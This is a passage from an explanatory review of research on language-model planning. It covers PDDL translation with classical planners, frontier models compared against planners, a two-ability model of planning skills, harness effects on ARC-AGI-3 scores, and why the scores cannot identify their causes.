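A similar division of labour also works on such problems. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a language model translates a written problem into PDDL, corrects the translation over several rounds, and passes it to a classical planner. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on four sets from PlanBench, a collection of planning problems.

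| Problems | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Blocksworld, disguised | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Logistics, disguised | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

GPT-5.4 could evidently state the problems correctly but often failed to find a plan, while Gemini 3 Flash could do both. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, marked the answers. When it marked the same set of results three times, the success rate varied by up to 12 points, which is far less than most of GPT-5.4's gains.

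The planner doesn't help if the translation is wrong. On hard versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% of problems alone but only 20% with the planner.

### Frontier models and classical planners

Classical planners outperformed language models on such problems for years. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that the strongest models have now caught up. The researchers generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The domains include Blocksworld, Sokoban, controlling an elevator and delivering packages. The new Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, and some require more than 1,000 steps.

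Each model had one attempt per problem and could not use tools, so it had to write the whole plan itself. The prompt contained the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but no suggested strategy. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem.

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced all the meaningful names with random strings. In Blocksworld, for instance, the words "stack" and "block" no longer appear. The renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, because the structure of the problem does not change. The table shows how many of the 360 problems each system solved.

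| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems than Scorpion Maidu, the best of the classical planners. This lead is about one standard error, so the two are effectively tied overall, but their results differ greatly by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 problems about serving sandwiches to children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On problems about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

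Random names reduced the number of problems solved by 41% for DeepSeek R1 and 26% for GPT-5, but by only 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The weaker models apparently relied more on what the words mean.

Even without the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning consistently identified four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, and never identified the other four. It may therefore have remembered methods for the domains it recognised. But recognition gave it no visible advantage, because it lost seven problems in each group of four.

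The models' reasoning also contains some direct evidence about strategy. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. Stechly and colleagues had to explain this strategy to GPT-4 in 2024, but Gemini used it without that explanation. The method is well known, so Gemini may have recalled it rather than compared it with alternatives. Recalling a suitable strategy is still a form of strategy selection, but without a random-choice baseline, we can't tell how much the choice contributed.

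The language models used far more computing power than the planners, which run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any valid plan. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and they write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage there.

### Two abilities in smaller models

Asking a model for a complete plan shows whether it can produce one, but not what it lacks if it fails. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* with 1,040 narrower questions of eight types. Some are about individual actions, such as which are possible now or where a given plan first breaks a rule. Others are about everything that could ever happen. In reachability questions, the model has to identify facts or actions that can never become possible. In landmark questions, it has to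 identify a fact that must be true at some point in every valid plan. In the problem with three blocks, "nothing is on A" is a landmark because every plan has to move A.

In one reachability question, the model had to name an action that can never happen in a delivery problem. One correct answer was unloading a package from a plane at a place with no airport. The model instead named an action that was possible immediately, a flight between two airports.

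The researchers tested 11 open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered directly and with step-by-step reasoning, and most also answered with files in which to keep notes. The researchers then looked for the simplest statistical model that could explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. The best one gives each language model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two difficulties, *b*₁ and *b*₂:

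P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

As in the Bradley-Terry model, σ converts a difference into a probability. The formula is called non-compensatory because it multiplies the two probabilities, so strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other.

The table uses the average difficulties that Huang and colleagues estimated for two question types. The ability values are invented, with θ₂ fixed at 0 and θ₁ rising from 1 to 3.

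| Question | *b*₁ | *b*₂ | Correct if θ₁ = 1 | Correct if θ₁ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the first invalid step in a plan | 1.51 | −1.64 | 31% | 68% |
| Reachability of a fact | −1.57 | 0.50 | 35% | 37% |

The improvement more than doubles the score on invalid steps but barely changes the score on reachability, which cannot exceed 38% while θ₂ stays at 0. In a compensatory model, which adds the abilities together, the same improvement would raise the reachability score from 35% to 80%.

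Huang and colleagues estimated how two abilities, which they call operational reasoning (θ₁) and structural enumeration (θ₂), change with the logarithm of model size. The coefficient was 4.34 for operational reasoning and 0.07 for structural enumeration. Step-by-step reasoning raised the first ability by 1.81 and lowered the second by 0.39. Greater size and step-by-step reasoning therefore seem to help a model judge individual actions but not survey what is possible overall.

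This conclusion rests on at most 33 combinations of model and prompting method, and the estimates have no error bars. It also concerns abilities inferred by a statistical model rather than raw scores. With step-by-step reasoning, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model answered 57% of the questions about reachable facts correctly, about twice the average score. The statistical model can attribute such a gain to operational reasoning, because these questions also require some of it.

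In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by giving this model a complete list of the reachable facts. Its score on those questions rose from 57% to 70%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, and a false list lowered the score considerably. The model could therefore use a correct list that it had not produced itself. But the complete list did not help with landmarks, where the score went from 54% to 52%, and it raised the score on unreachable actions only from 7% to 10%. Something other than a missing list must be limiting the model's scores on those questions.

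They also had the model write a program to list the possibilities. This lowered the score on reachable facts to 35%, mostly because the programs described the problem incorrectly, even though a program seems suitable for a survey. Using programs for the structural questions and words for the rest scored 55% overall, compared with 61% for always using words, so the best strategy for a problem also depends on what the model can carry out.

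Naming the right kind of reasoning in the prompt did not reliably help either. On structural questions, a prompt that asked explicitly for reasoning about landmarks and reachability helped most of the Qwen models but made all three Gemma models worse.

With step-by-step reasoning, the models averaged 69% on multiple-choice questions about unreachable actions but only 3% when they had to name such an action themselves. Recognising a good option is much easier than finding one, so experiments that offer a list, including CoPlanner, may miss a large part of what makes planning difficult.

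These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Corrêa and colleagues. Huang and colleagues did not test proprietary models, and the largest ones may not have the same weakness. A model can also solve many planning problems without surveying all the possibilities. Putting every Blocksworld block on the table always works, so a model that uses this strategy does not need to identify unreachable states.

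### Games that do not state the goal

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test that, unlike all these planning problems, does not state the rules or the goal. The model plays unfamiliar puzzle games and has to explore, learn what its actions do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Following instructions is not enough, since the model is not told the objective or a method.

Every frontier system tested at the benchmark's launch in March 2026 scored below 1%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quoted ARC Prize figures showing that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with an adapted one. Faisal (2026) also reports the 100% score in *ARC Prize 2026*.

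The two set-ups differ in their harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains this as the software around a model, which controls its tools, what it remembers between requests and how it handles a long history. The effect can be large:

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8 | about three times as high |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
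| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3 | 100 |

In July, the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, The Decoder reported. A model without its earlier reasoning may have to work out the game and its plan again at each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping the reasoning and summarising older material instead. With both settings enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

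The low scores therefore partly measured memory rather than planning. ARC Prize, which runs the test, replied that a fair comparison requires a standard set-up without settings specific to one company. The standard score is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, while the adapted score is better evidence of what a model can do when it retains its plan.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. It also describes the model turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them. Building a model of the game before acting is a general strategy, and the test includes no instruction to use it.

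It is less certain how much of the score reflects planning. The subtitle of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes performance on the test to perception rather than planning. A model that misreads the picture will fail however well it plans, so a higher score could come from seeing the games more accurately.

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on planning problems in which some facts were hidden. In each run, the model was assigned one of two approaches, either planning only from what it had observed or filling in the gaps with guesses. Both approaches solved a similar share of the problems. Guessing led to more failed attempts, but it needed about 40% fewer calls to the model when the prompt gave useful statistics about the hidden facts. The best approach therefore depends on whether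 it is more important to avoid failed attempts or to reduce calls. Because the approach was assigned, the experiment does not show whether the models would have chosen well.

### Why the scores do not identify the cause

Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, OpenAI changed the model, its training data and its reinforcement learning, and GPT-5 also reasons at length before answering. Any of these changes could have helped with planning, and they may depend on one another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model of that name to combined work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment.

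Corrêa and colleagues think that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.1 probably because it was trained on problems that require reasoning. This is plausible and fits the controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning taught small models to select a method, but Corrêa and colleagues' own comparison cannot confirm it. Testing DeepSeek V3, the instruction-tuned counterpart of R1, on the same 360 problems would have narrowed the possible explanations.

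The scores are even weaker evidence about preference fine-tuning. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 with human feedback, and it solved none of the problems. Without a score for its base model, which might also have solved none, this result does not show that human feedback failed to teach planning or did harm. CoPlanner's evidence has the same gap. The success of later models does not show that preference fine-tuning was useless either, because it may have contributed alongside the other changes.

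The effect of computing time is especially hard to separate from that of training. A model that writes thousands of words before answering can try a plan, find a mistake and start again. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned at much greater length when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Reinforcement learning may have taught it to use those tokens well, but with far fewer tokens it could not have searched as much.

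La Malfa and colleagues' results show that comparisons between model generations can be misleading. Without a planner, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 28% on the four sets of PlanBench problems, while the older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. A difference in how long the two models reasoned could explain the gap, since the newer model is unlikely to be so much worse at planning.

A higher score can also come from better execution. One wrong step invalidates a plan, so a model that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps would complete only about 13% of its 200-step plans, even if it always chose the right strategy. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% would raise this to 82%.

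Repeating the comparison by Stechly and colleagues with newer models would help distinguish choosing a strategy from carrying one out. In the original comparison, GPT-4 solved 44 percentage points more problems when its examples explained a strategy than when they explained only the rules. If a newer model gained little from the strategy explanation on problems that were still hard for it, it would probably be finding a suitable strategy by itself. To learn which kind of training was responsible, researchers would then have to run the same test on versions of one model that differed in training but used the same harness and reasoning limit.
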